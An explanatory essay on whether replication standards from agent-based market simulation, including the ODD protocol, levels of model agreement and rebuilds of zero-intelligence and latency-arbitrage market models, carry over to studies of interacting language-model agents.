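# Do replication standards from agent-based market simulation transfer to studies of interacting AI agents?

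## What is being compared, and what counts as a replication?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers follow rules and interact, while the researcher observes what the group as a whole produces. Economists use these models to study markets by programming the traders, choosing the rules of the exchange, and observing the resulting prices and trades. In recent years researchers have also built simulations in which some or all of the decision-makers are AI systems, usually large language models that receive a text description of their situation and answer with an action. Here, "AI-agent study" means one of these newer simulations.

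Replicating a published simulation means rebuilding it independently and checking whether it gives the published results. An agent-based simulation depends on dozens of small programming decisions, many of which the published article leaves out. People who build these models have worked on replication since the 1990s, and have developed a standard outline for describing a model (ODD, for Overview, Design concepts, Details), terms for how closely two models agree, and statistical tests of that agreement. These practices may not carry over to AI agents, because nobody can write out a language model's behaviour as a set of rules.

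### Two small markets

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that post prices at random. Their market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade happens as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's.

In a market, an order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose buy orders are waiting at $1.80 and $1.90, and sell orders at $2.10 and $2.30. The bid is $1.90, the ask is $2.10, and the spread is 20 cents. If a seller then offers at $1.85, the order trades immediately with the buyer at $1.90, the bid drops to $1.80, and the spread widens to 30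 cents.

Surplus is the traders' total gain. If the buyer values the good at *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and they trade at price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. Together they gain *v* − *c*, so the price affects only how they split the surplus. Allocative efficiency is the surplus a market realises divided by the largest surplus that any set of trades could have realised.

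Gode and Sunder's traders acted at random, except that they could not buy above their own value or sell below their own cost. With that limit, efficiency came close to 100 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from clever or motivated traders. Researchers call such programs zero-intelligence traders, and many later market models use some version of them.

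In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language models in the same kind of market, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose private limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply and demand cross at $2.00 and six trades, and the most surplus a round can yield is $7.50. On each turn the program picks a trader who has not yet traded, sends the model a text with that trader's limit, the current bid and ask and the history of past orders, and asks for a price. The model's instructions are to maximise profit. A round lasts at most 300 turns and an experiment has five rounds. The group repeated each experiment ten times with different seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random draws.

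When every trader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, average efficiency per round was between 36 and 67 percent. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 79 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the last. The GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved on one another's prices a cent at a time, and rounds ended before the bid and the ask met.

Testing whether a language model trades worse than a random number generator would require putting both in the same market. The 36 percent figure and Gode and Sunder's figure come from separate programs, each with its own market rules, so comparing them doesn't settle the question. Struski and colleagues also concede that a longer round might have produced more trades.

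### Four activities that share a name

Struski and colleagues describe their work as replicating the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 market experiments, with language models in place of human subjects. This is a normal use of the word, but it does not meet the definition above, because they replaced the subjects whose behaviour Smith had measured. People tend to use "replication" for four activities that address different questions.

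Rerunning means executing the original authors' code again. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, but not that it does what the article describes, because the rerun repeats any mistake or unmentioned decision in the code. Reruns do not always succeed. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) ran code for a well-known market model that its original authors had released with a later study. The output did not match the numbers in the original article.

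Replication rebuilds a model from the article's description, so it tests both the description and the result. If the rebuilt model gives a different result, either somebody made an error or the article left out something that mattered. Agreement is informative because a second programmer got the same result after independently making every decision the article didn't mention.

Testing robustness means deliberately changing a choice to see whether the result survives. Gode and Sunder's market shows how this differs from replication. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates their results and traces them to a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. A companion study, *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, examines one such assumption in the original set-up, that traders draw new prices after every trade. Without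 the new draws, forbidding traders to deal at a loss is no longer enough to make the double auction efficient. The 1993 result therefore replicates, but its best-known interpretation needs a qualification about market rules that faithfully rebuilding the model would not have revealed.

Validation compares the simulation with the world, as Struski and colleagues did when they compared their language models with Smith's human traders. In Smith's data, the typical distance of prices from the equilibrium shrank over five rounds from 11.8 to 3.5 percent of the equilibrium price; with GPT-5.4 mini it was still 11.7 percent at the end. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that researchers who simulate societies have put nearly all their checking effort into validation, testing whether the agents look realistic,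 and very little into testing whether the findings hold under small changes of design.

A model can pass every replication attempt and still misrepresent the world. Ten laboratories could rebuild a market of random traders and get identical results without learning how pension funds trade. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) warned in *Aligning Simulation Models*, which gave the field its vocabulary for agreement between models, that testing two models for equivalence would not replace checking them against reality. Replication does provide confidence that a claim about the model is true of the model as described. Without that confidence, it is hard to know what a comparison with the world is testing.

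### Levels of agreement

The vocabulary comes from an attempt to make two quite different models agree. One was Robert Axelrod's simulation of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, and each has a handful of attributes, such as dress or religious practice, with several possible values. The program picks a village at random, then one of its neighbours, then an attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first copies its neighbour's value for another attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore influence each other more often and become more similar. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or different on every attribute, and the outcome of interest is the number of distinct cultural regions left.

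Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein had a much larger model, Sugarscape, whose agents move, eat, trade and fight. Together with Axelrod and Michael Cohen, they asked whether Sugarscape, cut down to its cultural part, would give Axelrod's numbers. Axtell and Epstein worked from a draft of Axelrod's article and deliberately did not use his code. They stopped the agents from moving, put one on every cell, removed the wrap-around edges of the grid, and substituted Axelrod's copying rule. They still needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities in the text. Two months later, Axtell noticed that his program changed the neighbour, whereas Axelrod's changed the village whose turn it was.

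After that correction, the group compared twelve settings: nine combinations of attributes and values with ten runs each, and three grid sizes with forty runs each. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two models in eleven settings. The exception was the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

The group traced this to a difference they had noticed at the outset and judged too small to bother with. Sugarscape shuffles its list of agents and gives each one a turn before any gets a second. Axelrod's program draws an agent at random for each turn, so some act twice before others have acted once. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to random draws, its average on the large grid rose to 14.8 and the tests no longer showed a difference between the models in any setting.

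Matching in eleven of twelve settings is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds. In five of the matching settings, every run of both models ended with a single region, and four more were compared using ten runs per model, which would have revealed only a large difference. Axtell and colleagues noted that, under the usual kind of test, running fewer simulations makes it easier to declare two models equivalent. The mismatch on the large grid is arguably more valuable than the matches, because it shows that a detail four experienced modellers had dismissed nearly halved a result.

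The mixed outcome led them to distinguish three levels of agreement. Numerical identity means that two implementations give exactly the same output from the same settings, which nobody expects of independently written models that involve chance. Distributional equivalence means that the outputs are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means only that the models show the same qualitative relations. Sugarscape met this last standard even before the fix, because both models left fewer regions on the 20 × 20 grid than on the 10 × 10 grid. This decrease was the surprising part of Axelrod's result.

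Ratliff-Crain and colleagues added an intermediate level, quantitative alignment, because the article whose model they were rebuilding reported average surpluses but not their spread. A rebuilt model meets this standard when a published mean lies within the range of means it produces. The standard is weaker than distributional equivalence, since two models can share a mean and differ widely from run to run.

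Which level anyone can test depends on what the original authors published. All four need a precise account of how the model works, and then:

| Level | What the original authors must also supply |
|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Random-number generator, seeds and exact outputs; in practice, the code as well |
| Distributional equivalence | The result of every run, or at least the distribution of results |
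| Quantitative alignment | Means as numbers, with the number of runs behind them |
| Relational equivalence | Graphs or statements that show the direction of each effect |

For the Sugarscape comparison, Axelrod had to provide all 210 individual results behind his published averages, which was easy because the work was recent.

Struski and colleagues have released the data from their experiments, so a researcher could rebuild their market and test it for distributional equivalence, though against only ten runs for each language model. Numerical identity would be harder to achieve. A seed in their program can fix which trader moves next, but the prices come from models on OpenAI's and Google's servers, and the team ran these models at a setting that makes their output partly random.

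### Stand-ins and subjects

Language models play two roles in these studies, one of which is to stand in for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) limits its argument to agents that represent individual people. Ye and colleagues set a similar limit, excluding teams of models that work on a task and simulations whose actors are robots or states.

In the other role, the AI system is what the researcher is studying. Struski and colleagues contrast agent-based models, which use agents as instruments for studying the economy, with their own work, which studies the agents' behaviour. Companies may soon use such agents to trade on their behalf, and how GPT-5.4 trades would then matter whether or not any human trades that way.

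What a replication has to hold fixed depends on whether the models stand in for people or are themselves the subject. If they stand in for people, the choice of model is a technical detail, and a finding should survive a switch to a different one. If GPT-5.4 is the subject, rebuilding the market with another model produces a new study of something else. The benchmark for validation changes too. Some researchers have read prices above the competitive level as a sign that AI sellers collude. Struski and colleagues object that this assumes non-colluding agents would reach the competitive price, which theirs did not reliably do. Human behaviour is the wrong benchmark in such studies, which first need a baseline for the models themselves.

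The boundary between simulating people and studying AI agents is blurred. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations for gaps in their descriptions. They excluded studies of task completion and of non-human actors, but their sample still includes work on how language models themselves behave in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the available evidence on reporting concerns social simulation, so applying it to AI agents that do real work for clients requires a further inference.

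### The question in testable form

Whether the standards transfer should be judged separately for each practice. A practice transfers unchanged if researchers can apply it to AI agents without modification and it still achieves what it does for rule-based models. A written description must let an outside researcher rebuild the simulation without guessing. A test of agreement, when comparing two batches of runs from the same program, must report a difference no more often than its stated error rate.

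Other practices may need additions, meaning that they work only if researchers also record or measure something that a rule-based model does not have, such as the exact text each agent receives. A practice fails if no addition would make it work, because it relies on something researchers can neither keep nor obtain. Rerunning is the obvious candidate for failure because it requires the whole program to still exist, and the company that hosts a language model can withdraw it.

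## What does an ODD description contain, and is it enough to rebuild a model?

Agent-based modelling has no equivalent of mathematical notation, which can describe a whole equation-based model to any trained reader. According to *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020), when ecologists began using agent-based models widely in the 1990s, nobody knew where in an article to put each kind of information or how much detail to give. Many descriptions left out too much for anyone to rebuild the model.

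In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and 27 co-authors proposed ODD to fellow ecologists as a standard way to describe models. It has a fixed set of headings, in a fixed order, under which modellers describe a model in ordinary language, with equations and short algorithms where they help. The text should make sense to someone who doesn't know the programming language. Grimm and others revised the protocol in 2010, by which time more than 50 publications had used it, and again in 2020, when they added detailed instructions and advice on linking the text to the code. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm 2020) gives the instructions for each heading. The goal is for a reader to be able to reproduce the entire model from its written description.

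### A market in seven elements

ODD has seven elements. The first three give the overview, the fourth covers design concepts, and the last three give the details. The example below is a complete description of a small double auction. Its order rules follow Gode and Sunder, its traders' limits come from the market that Struski and colleagues built for language models, and the remaining numbers are illustrative.

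1. *Purpose and patterns.* Authors state the question the model should answer and the observations that would count as success. This market tests whether traders who choose prices at random, but never deal at a loss, realise nearly all the available surplus. The pattern to reproduce is an average allocative efficiency close to 100 percent.

2. *Entities, state variables and scales.* State variables are whatever the program would have to save in order to stop a run and later resume it in exactly the same state. The entities are 11 buyers, 11 sellers and one order book. Each trader has a fixed role, a fixed limit in dollars (a buyer's value or a seller's cost) and a yes-or-no record of whether it has traded. The order book holds at most one bid and one ask, with the owner of each, and a count of turns. Time passes in turns, with one order per turn and at most 1,000 turns per run. The model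 does not represent space.

3. *Process overview and scheduling.* Authors list everything that happens in a time step, who does it, in what order, and when each variable changes. On each turn the program picks one trader at random, with equal chances, from all those who have not yet traded. That trader carries out the submodel "quote". The order book then carries out "match" and changes immediately, before the next turn. The run ends after 1,000 turns, or sooner if everyone has traded.

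4. *Design concepts.* Authors comment on 11 concepts that help readers compare models. The basic principle here is that market rules may substitute for clever traders. Prices and efficiency emerge from the trading, while the ban on losses is a rule the modeller imposes. Traders sense only their own role and limit, not the bid or the ask, and interact through the order book. Chance decides who acts and at what price. The program records the price, buyer and seller of every trade and calculates efficiency at the end of the run. The model has no adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction or collectives.

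5. *Initialization.* The run starts with one buyer and one seller at each limit from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents. Nobody has traded, the order book is empty and the turn count is zero. Only the seed differs between runs.

6. *Input data.* Authors describe any outside data that drive the model while it runs, such as daily rainfall or a recorded series of share prices. This market uses none.

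7. *Submodels.* Authors give the full rules of every process. In "quote", a buyer with value *v* draws a price in whole cents between $0.01 and *v*, and a seller with cost *c* draws one between *c* and $4.00, with every price in the range equally likely. In "match", a buy price at or above the ask trades at the ask. Otherwise it becomes the new bid if there is no bid or if it is higher than the old one, and the program discards the losing order. Sell prices follow the mirror image of these rules. After a trade, the program marks both traders as having traded and empties the order book. Efficiency is the sum of *v* − *c* over all trades, divided by $7.50.

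### Details that ordinary prose leaves out

An article might describe the same market in one sentence, as 11 buyers and 11 sellers who post random prices within their limits until the round ends. That description would be accurate, but a reader could build several different markets from it.

The sentence leaves open, for example, whether a trader can act twice before the others have acted once. That detail nearly halved the number of cultural regions in Axtell and colleagues' comparison. Under the scheduling heading, authors have to state the order in which agents act and whether a change takes effect at once or only after everyone has acted. If changes took effect only at the end, all 22 traders would quote before anybody could trade, and the program would need a rule for matching a whole batch of orders.

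Initial values matter most when a study runs several rounds in a row. Unfilled orders from one round might carry over to the next, or the order book might start empty, and most readers would not think to ask which.

The submodels contain the numbers that look too trivial to report. For instance, "a random price above cost" needs an upper limit. With a limit of $4.00, a seller whose cost is $0.75 will ask for $2.00 or less about 39 percent of the time. With a limit of $40.00, that share falls to about 3 percent, and many more turns will pass without a trade.

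Other rules change a study's conclusion. Traders in this market draw a new price every time the program picks them. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed this redrawing from Gode and Sunder's model and also compared random traders with traders who learn. It found that learning raised efficiency sharply when traders did not redraw and lowered it slightly when they did. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite answers about whether learning makes a market more efficient if their models differed only in this rule, which an ODD description gives under "Submodels".

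ODD is better at drawing out some of these details than others. The scheduling checklist covers the order of action and the timing of updates, so an author who follows it has to address both. The submodel checklist is more general. It covers each submodel's equations, algorithms and parameters, how the author chose the parameter values, and the analyses used to test the submodel. An author who has never thought of redrawing prices as a choice can complete that checklist without mentioning the redrawing.

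### Eighteen models, rebuilt by hand

The main evidence that ODD helps human programmers is *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025). It reports replications done in 2009, 15 years before publication. They covered 17 published models and one unpublished model, from fields including ecology, epidemiology and game theory, but no very complex models. For each model, someone who had not helped develop it rewrote the original description under the ODD headings, programmed the model in NetLogo, a free language designed for agent-based modelling, and tried to reproduce at least one main result. Most of the replicators were experienced modellers, though new or nearly new to ODD and NetLogo. Three were beginners who had help from colleagues.

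The article's text reports 15 successes, two partial successes and one failure, but its results table lists 14 successes, two partial successes and two failures. A notice on the NetLogo forum, *Replicating models with NetLogo and the ODD protocol*, also gives 14 successes. The text and table differ on a 1999 model of how parents provision their young, which the table marks as a failure.

The standards were lenient: a replication was a "success" if its main results were qualitatively the same as the original's, which is relational equivalence, and a partial success if this held for only some scenarios. One of the successes is Axelrod's model of culture, whose replicator needed eight days and reported no gaps in the published description. Axtell and colleagues, who applied statistical tests to their own version of the model, had found the draft article ambiguous.

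Missing information seems to explain most of the failures. Eight of the original descriptions had gaps: six lacked equations or rules, four lacked parameter values, one lacked parameter ranges and one lacked the order of events. According to the table, all ten models without gaps were replicated successfully. Of the eight with gaps, four were replicated successfully, two were replicated partially and two failed. One of the failures was the unpublished model of how cultural innovation helped early humans spread, which its replicator could not reproduce even though the original authors answered questions. The pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, since a person whose numbers don't match has more reason to look for gaps.

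This is weaker support for ODD than it first appears. The replicators began with descriptions in various formats, so the exercise tested ODD as a checklist for reading other people's articles, not whether a description written in ODD by the original author is enough to rebuild a model. Nobody rebuilt the same models without ODD for comparison, and the design can't separate ODD's contribution from NetLogo's. The exercise does show that replicating a simple model takes little time. The work took between two and 12 days, with an average of five, and testing and debugging usually took the most time.

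Complex models are harder to rebuild. Grimm and colleagues discuss a 2017 attempt by Donkin and others to rebuild a fairly complex model in NetLogo. The NetLogo version did not match the original at any level, even the relational one. Donkin's team then rebuilt that version in Repast, and the two did not match either. The team blamed differences between the platforms, because NetLogo has ready-made commands for much of what agents do, while Repast programmers write more of it from scratch. An incomplete article cannot have caused the second mismatch, since the team was copying its own program.

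### Programs written from a complete ODD text

Testing whether a full ODD description is enough to rebuild a model requires a model with such a description, a trusted program to compare against, and a programmer who sees only the text. *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?* (Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) met these conditions, with language models as the programmers. The test case was PPHPC, a predator-prey model that members of the same group had published in 2015 as a benchmark for such comparisons. Prey eat food that regrows on a grid, and predators eat prey. Both lose energy as they move, and each has a chance of reproducing once it has enough energy.

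The team gave each language model the whole ODD text and asked for a Python function with specified inputs and outputs. The models could not search the web or run code, and each had six attempts. The article gives the number of models as 17 but reports results for 16, for a total of 96 attempts.

A program first had to complete a trial run of five time steps. The team then ran it and the NetLogo reference version 30 times each under each of two parameter settings, with 4,000 steps per run. For every run, the team joined six series of output, such as the numbers of prey and predators, into one long list, then condensed the lists into a smaller set of numbers that kept at least 80 percent of the variation. It compared the two batches with the energy test, which checks whether runs from different programs lie further apart than runs from the same program. A program passed this test of distributional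 equivalence if it showed no difference from the reference at the 1 percent level under either setting.

Twenty of the 96 attempts (21 percent) passed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed all six times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet four times. Grok 3 and Mistral Large passed three times each, and two DeepSeek models twice each. None of the smaller models the team ran on its own computers passed.

The programs that almost worked are the most useful result for anyone planning a replication. Of the 35 programs that ran to the end and produced output in the right format, 15 simulated something other than PPHPC. Three of those 15 matched the reference under the first setting and failed only under the second, where the populations are denser, so a replicator who checked only the first setting would have accepted them.

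GPT-4.1's results suggest that the ODD description was sufficient to rebuild the model. GPT-4.1 produced a matching program in all six attempts, so the description probably contains the necessary information, and the other models' failures probably came mostly from misreading it or from coding errors. However, the description and several programs based on it had been public for years, so GPT-4.1 may have been trained on them, although Fachada and colleagues know of no public version in Python. The pass mark was also generous. At the more usual 5 percent level, three of the 20 programs would have failed, including one of GPT-4.1's.

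The 21 percent figure will become outdated, because it describes the language models of July 2025. The finding about the text should hold for longer, but it applies to an unusually good text. Fachada and colleagues treat PPHPC as close to the best case, since published descriptions are often incomplete or ambiguous.

### Ambiguity and missing checks

ODD's developers acknowledge that many ODD descriptions lack the detail needed to rebuild a model without its code. In the 2020 update, Grimm and colleagues report that users struggle with basic terms such as "state variable" and that some descriptions are sloppy or incomplete. They think the main reason is that modellers describe the model in their heads, which is always simpler than the program, and they advise describing what the program does instead.

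Omissions are harder to catch in a long description. A typical ODD description takes five to ten pages, and one for a very complex model can exceed 30 or 40. Journals therefore tend to put it in a supplement, where reviewers may read it less carefully or not at all. The 2020 update includes a template for a short summary in the main article and a way to nest one ODD inside another when a submodel is large. These make a long description easier to use but do nothing more to help the author notice what is missing.

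A more basic objection is that even careful prose is ambiguous, and that only the code specifies exactly what a model does. Grimm and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend using the same names for variables and submodels in the text and the program, and marking where the code implements each numbered equation. The developers of BEEHAVE, a model of honeybee colonies, went further and put the description and the code in a single file, with links between them. Such links let a sceptical reader check the text against the program, but someone still has to do so.

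Even if the code were published, a replicator would still need the description. In *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models*, Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz (2024) describe moving a model of attitude formation from NetLogo to Python. They had the NetLogo program but concluded that translating it directly was impractical, because the two languages organise agents too differently. They first worked out a version of the model that did not depend on either language, then programmed from that. A description independent of the code also gives a replicator something to test the code against.

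Two later proposals rely less on free text. *Visual ODD* (Szangolies, Rohwäder et al., 2024) introduced a standard diagram, meant to help readers grasp a model quickly and to make figures in articles and posters more uniform. The diagram addresses the length of ODD descriptions but can't do much about their ambiguity, because it has room for less detail than the text it accompanies.

In *VISA*, Zhou He (2026) proposes replacing the prose with eight linked tables. Four cover the agents' types, their variables, what each can sense, and the functions that determine their behaviour. The other four cover outside data, inputs and outputs, the schedule, and validation. Because the entries are symbols with explicit cross-references, a computer can check them against 19 consistency rules. For example, such a check should flag a "match" function that is listed in the auction's table of functions but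 never called in the schedule.

Zhou He also objects that many of ODD's headings are redundant for simple models. The auction supports this objection, since five of its 11 design concepts are marked as absent. According to Grimm's guidance, the design concepts are not needed to replicate a model but are included to show how its developers thought.

The consistency rules compare the tables with one another, not with the original program. If the tables for the auction omitted the rule that the order book empties after a trade, all eight could still agree and describe the wrong market. Catching that error requires building a new program from the tables and comparing its results with the published ones. VISA includes instructions for language models to write the tables, check them and generate the code. In a trial on three models built by other researchers, this procedure reproduced two NetLogo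 models in Python. The third, an industrial model, passed all 19 rules, but nobody could rebuild it from the tables because it relied on a proprietary movement library and unavailable data. Zhou He counts this as progress, since the tables at least show what is missing. Three models, chosen and tested by the protocol's author, are too few to show that tables work better than a good ODD text.

One format may not serve every purpose. *Standardised and transparent model descriptions for agent-based models* (2014) sorted descriptions into types and assessed how useful each was for different purposes. The auction needs a description that a newcomer can follow and one that a programmer can implement without guessing, and these could well be separate documents.

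### A standard from ecology

By November 2019, Google Scholar listed 2,258 citations of the original ODD article and 1,783 of the 2010 update. Other researchers have extended the protocol. For instance, ODD+D adds headings for human decision-making, and Downes and colleagues' ODD+LLM does something similar for language models.

ODD is less widely used than its citations suggest. Grimm and colleagues searched Scopus for articles on agent-based simulation and found that the proportion citing ODD had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Across all fields, it had changed little since 2011. They suggest that economists, who don't usually read ecology journals, may never have come across ODD or may think it is meant for animals and plants. Anyone rebuilding a published market model will therefore probably have to work from ordinary prose.

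## What was found when published market models were rebuilt?

American shares trade on many exchanges (17 in 2025), and news of a price on one exchange takes a moment to reach traders on the others. Latency arbitrage means profiting from that delay with a faster connection. Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, built an agent-based model to measure what it costs ordinary investors. Studies and policy briefs on redesigning exchanges have cited their results. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues rebuilt the model from the article so they could extend it. They found that several of the article's conclusions depended on how they programmed one trading rule, which Wah and Wellman had introduced in two sentences.

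### Two exchanges and a delayed price feed

The model has one security, which trades on either one exchange or two. Each exchange is a double auction, and every order is for a single unit. The security has a fundamental value that all traders know and that wanders around 100,000. At each time step *t* it becomes

*r*ₜ = max(0, κ × 100,000 + (1 − κ) × *r*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ)

where *u*ₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of about 2,236, and κ sets how strongly the value returns to its average.

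The ordinary traders are zero-intelligence traders with some additions. Each arrives at random moments and then goes through the same steps:

1. It cancels its previous order if that order is still waiting.
2. It decides at random whether to buy or sell.
3. It values one unit by forecasting the fundamental value at the end of the run and adding a private benefit, which falls with every unit it already holds.
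4. It draws a random profit margin and bids that much below its valuation, or asks that much above it.
5. It sends the order to an exchange.

Half of the traders belong to each exchange. Traders see their own exchange's bid and ask immediately, but learn about the other exchange only from a consolidated feed. The feed shows the best bid and ask anywhere in the market, with a delay of a fixed number of steps. A trader sends an order to its own exchange unless the feed shows that the order would trade immediately at a better price on the other one.

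The arbitrageur sees both exchanges without delay. In Wah and Wellman's example, the feed shows a bid of 104 and an ask of 110. A seller on the first exchange asks for 105, finds no buyer and waits. One step later, the feed still does not show this ask, so a buyer on the second exchange who would pay 109 sees 110 as the lowest ask and waits too. The two could have traded with each other, but instead the arbitrageur buys at 105, sells at 109 and keeps the difference of 4.

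Wah and Wellman ran the model in three environments:

| Environment | Traders | Average steps between a trader's arrivals | κ | Steps per run | Feed delays tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 0.05 | 15,000 | 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 600, 700, 900 |
| 2 | 238 | 200 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0, 50, 100 |
| 3 | 58 | 200 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |

Each environment has one setting with a single exchange and one with two exchanges and no delay. Every longer delay adds two more settings, with and without the arbitrageur. That makes 16, 6 and 10 settings, or 32 in all. (Wah and Wellman also tested an exchange that matches orders in periodic batches, which the replicators left out.)

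The traders' margins differ between settings. Wah and Wellman gave the traders 11 strategies to choose from and searched each setting for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies in which no trader could gain by switching alone. They then drew 500 populations of traders from that mix and ran each one 100 times, so each published average covers 50,000 runs. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues used the published mixes rather than repeating the search.

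### What the replicators had to decide

Even a careful article about a model like this leaves many small decisions to whoever rebuilds it. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues recorded theirs, including these:

- **Starting value.** Wah and Wellman do not say where the fundamental value begins. The replicators started it at its average.
- **Rounding.** Prices are whole numbers but valuations are not, and somebody has to decide at which stage of the calculation to round.
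- **Arrival times.** A random waiting time might come out as 13.4 steps. The replicators rounded up, so that no trader could arrive twice in the same step.
- **A feed with no delay.** The feed could update instantly, or it could queue behind traders due to act in the same step, who would then see old prices. The replicators made it instant.
- **Execution time.** Every trade joins an order that was waiting to one that has just arrived. Including the new order's wait of zero, as the replicators did, halves the average.
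- **The spread.** Wah and Wellman report the median spread over a run, without saying whether to take it over time steps or over changes in the quotes. They also do not say what to do when an exchange has no bid, or when the best bid on one exchange is above the best ask on the other.

Taking the median over quotes rather than time steps could matter a good deal. Suppose the spread is 10 for 900 steps, and then three new quotes in the last 100 steps each leave it at 40. The median over time steps is 10, while the median over quotes, which the replicators used, is 40.

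A misprint in a table in the original article also gives the arrival rate in environments 2 and 3 as 0.0005, instead of the 0.005 given in the text. A replicator who used the table's value would have had each trader arrive every 2,000 steps instead of every 200. In environment 3, each trader would then have arrived only two or three times in the whole run.

Most of these decisions seem to have been harmless. With a single exchange, the rebuilt model's average surplus was within half a percent of the published figure in all three environments, and its spreads and execution times looked the same on a graph. The starting value, rounding and arrival times also apply to a single exchange, so a bad guess about any of them would probably have changed these results. The serious disagreements appeared only with two exchanges and a delayed feed.

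### The greedy rule

In what Ratliff-Crain and colleagues call the greedy strategy, a trader checks before posting an order whether it could get most of the profit it wants immediately. Each trader has a threshold η between 0 and 1. Wah and Wellman describe the rule in two sentences. In the first, they write that a trader takes the current quote instead of posting its own price if the quote would give it at least the fraction η of the surplus it is asking for. In the second, they write that setting η to 1 is equivalent to having no such rule.

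Anyone programming this has to decide which of the two quotes a trader sees counts as current, and what price the trader submits to "take" it. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues chose the better of the two quotes and submitted the quoted price. They later found a different version in MarketSim, a program that Wah and Wellman's research group had released. The table shows both rules for a buyer who values a unit at *v* and has drawn the price *p*. The rules for sellers are the mirror image.

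| Step | Best-guess rule | MarketSim rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find the ask | `ask = min(own_ask, feed_ask)` | `ask = own_ask` |
| Test it | `if v - ask >= eta * (v - p):` | `if v - ask >= eta * (v - p):` |
| Change the price | `p = ask` | `p = v` |
| Choose an exchange | `if feed_ask < own_ask and p >= feed_ask: use the other exchange` | the same |

Suppose a buyer on exchange 1 values a unit at 120 and draws a margin of 20, so it intends to bid 100. With η at 0.4, it will accept any quote that leaves it a surplus of at least 8. The ask on its own exchange is 110. The feed shows an ask of 105 on exchange 2, but somebody has just bought that unit, and the lowest ask there is now 125.

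Under the best-guess rule, the buyer sees the ask of 105, which would give it a gain of 15, and changes its bid to 105. The order goes to exchange 2, where there is no seller at that price, and waits. If a seller arrives in time, the buyer gains 15.

Under the MarketSim rule, the buyer considers only the ask of 110, which would give it a gain of 10, and raises its bid to its full valuation of 120. The higher bid would be harmless on the buyer's own exchange, because a trade takes place at the waiting order's price, 110. But the order still goes to exchange 2 because of the feed, and it becomes a waiting bid of 120 there while exchange 1 has a unit on sale for 110. The arbitrageur buys at 110, sells to the buyer at 120 and keeps the 10 that the buyer could have gained.

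Without a delay, the feed would have shown 110 as the best ask anywhere, and the buyer would have paid 110 under either rule. With one exchange, the two rules always lead to the same trades, so the single-exchange results could not reveal the problem.

The averages for environment 1 with a delay of 100 steps show how much the rule matters:

| Version | Trader surplus, one exchange | Trader surplus, two exchanges, no arbitrageur | Trader surplus, two exchanges with arbitrageur | Arbitrageur's profit |
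|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wah and Wellman | 10,383 | 10,373 | 5,919 | 3,487 |
| Rebuilt, best-guess rule | 10,425 | 12,353 | 11,087 | 477 |
| Rebuilt, MarketSim rule | 10,425 | 10,165 | 4,886 | 4,279 |

The two rebuilt versions differ only in the greedy rule. When the arbitrageur is present, switching from the best-guess rule to the MarketSim rule cuts the traders' surplus by more than half and multiplies the arbitrageur's profit by nine.

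### Which conclusions changed

Wah and Wellman concluded that splitting a market between two exchanges can help traders by preventing some inefficient trades, but that latency arbitrage cancels the benefit. In their results, traders facing an arbitrageur on two exchanges did better than traders on a single exchange in only one of 13 settings. With the best-guess rule, they did better in 12 of the 13, but with the MarketSim rule, they again did better in only one.

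The conclusions about speed changed too. Wah and Wellman found that fragmentation did not generally shorten the time an order took to trade, and that the arbitrageur mostly lengthened it or made no difference. Under the best-guess rule, fragmentation shortened this time in every setting, and the arbitrageur usually shortened it further. Fragmentation also narrowed the spread between the best bid and ask in the market as a whole, although spreads on the individual exchanges were wider in most settings.

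The finding that gives the original article its title did replicate. Under either rule, traders on two exchanges earned less with an arbitrageur than without one, though the loss was often small under the best-guess rule. In the setting above, that loss was 10 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original.

The reversal is limited by its use of borrowed strategies. Wah and Wellman's traders used the margins that were best for them under the original program's greedy rule, whatever that rule was. Under the best-guess rule, the same mixes may no longer be equilibria, and traders who could choose again might choose differently. The comparison therefore shows how the rule affects a fixed population of traders, not what Wah and Wellman would have concluded if they had used the best-guess rule from the start.

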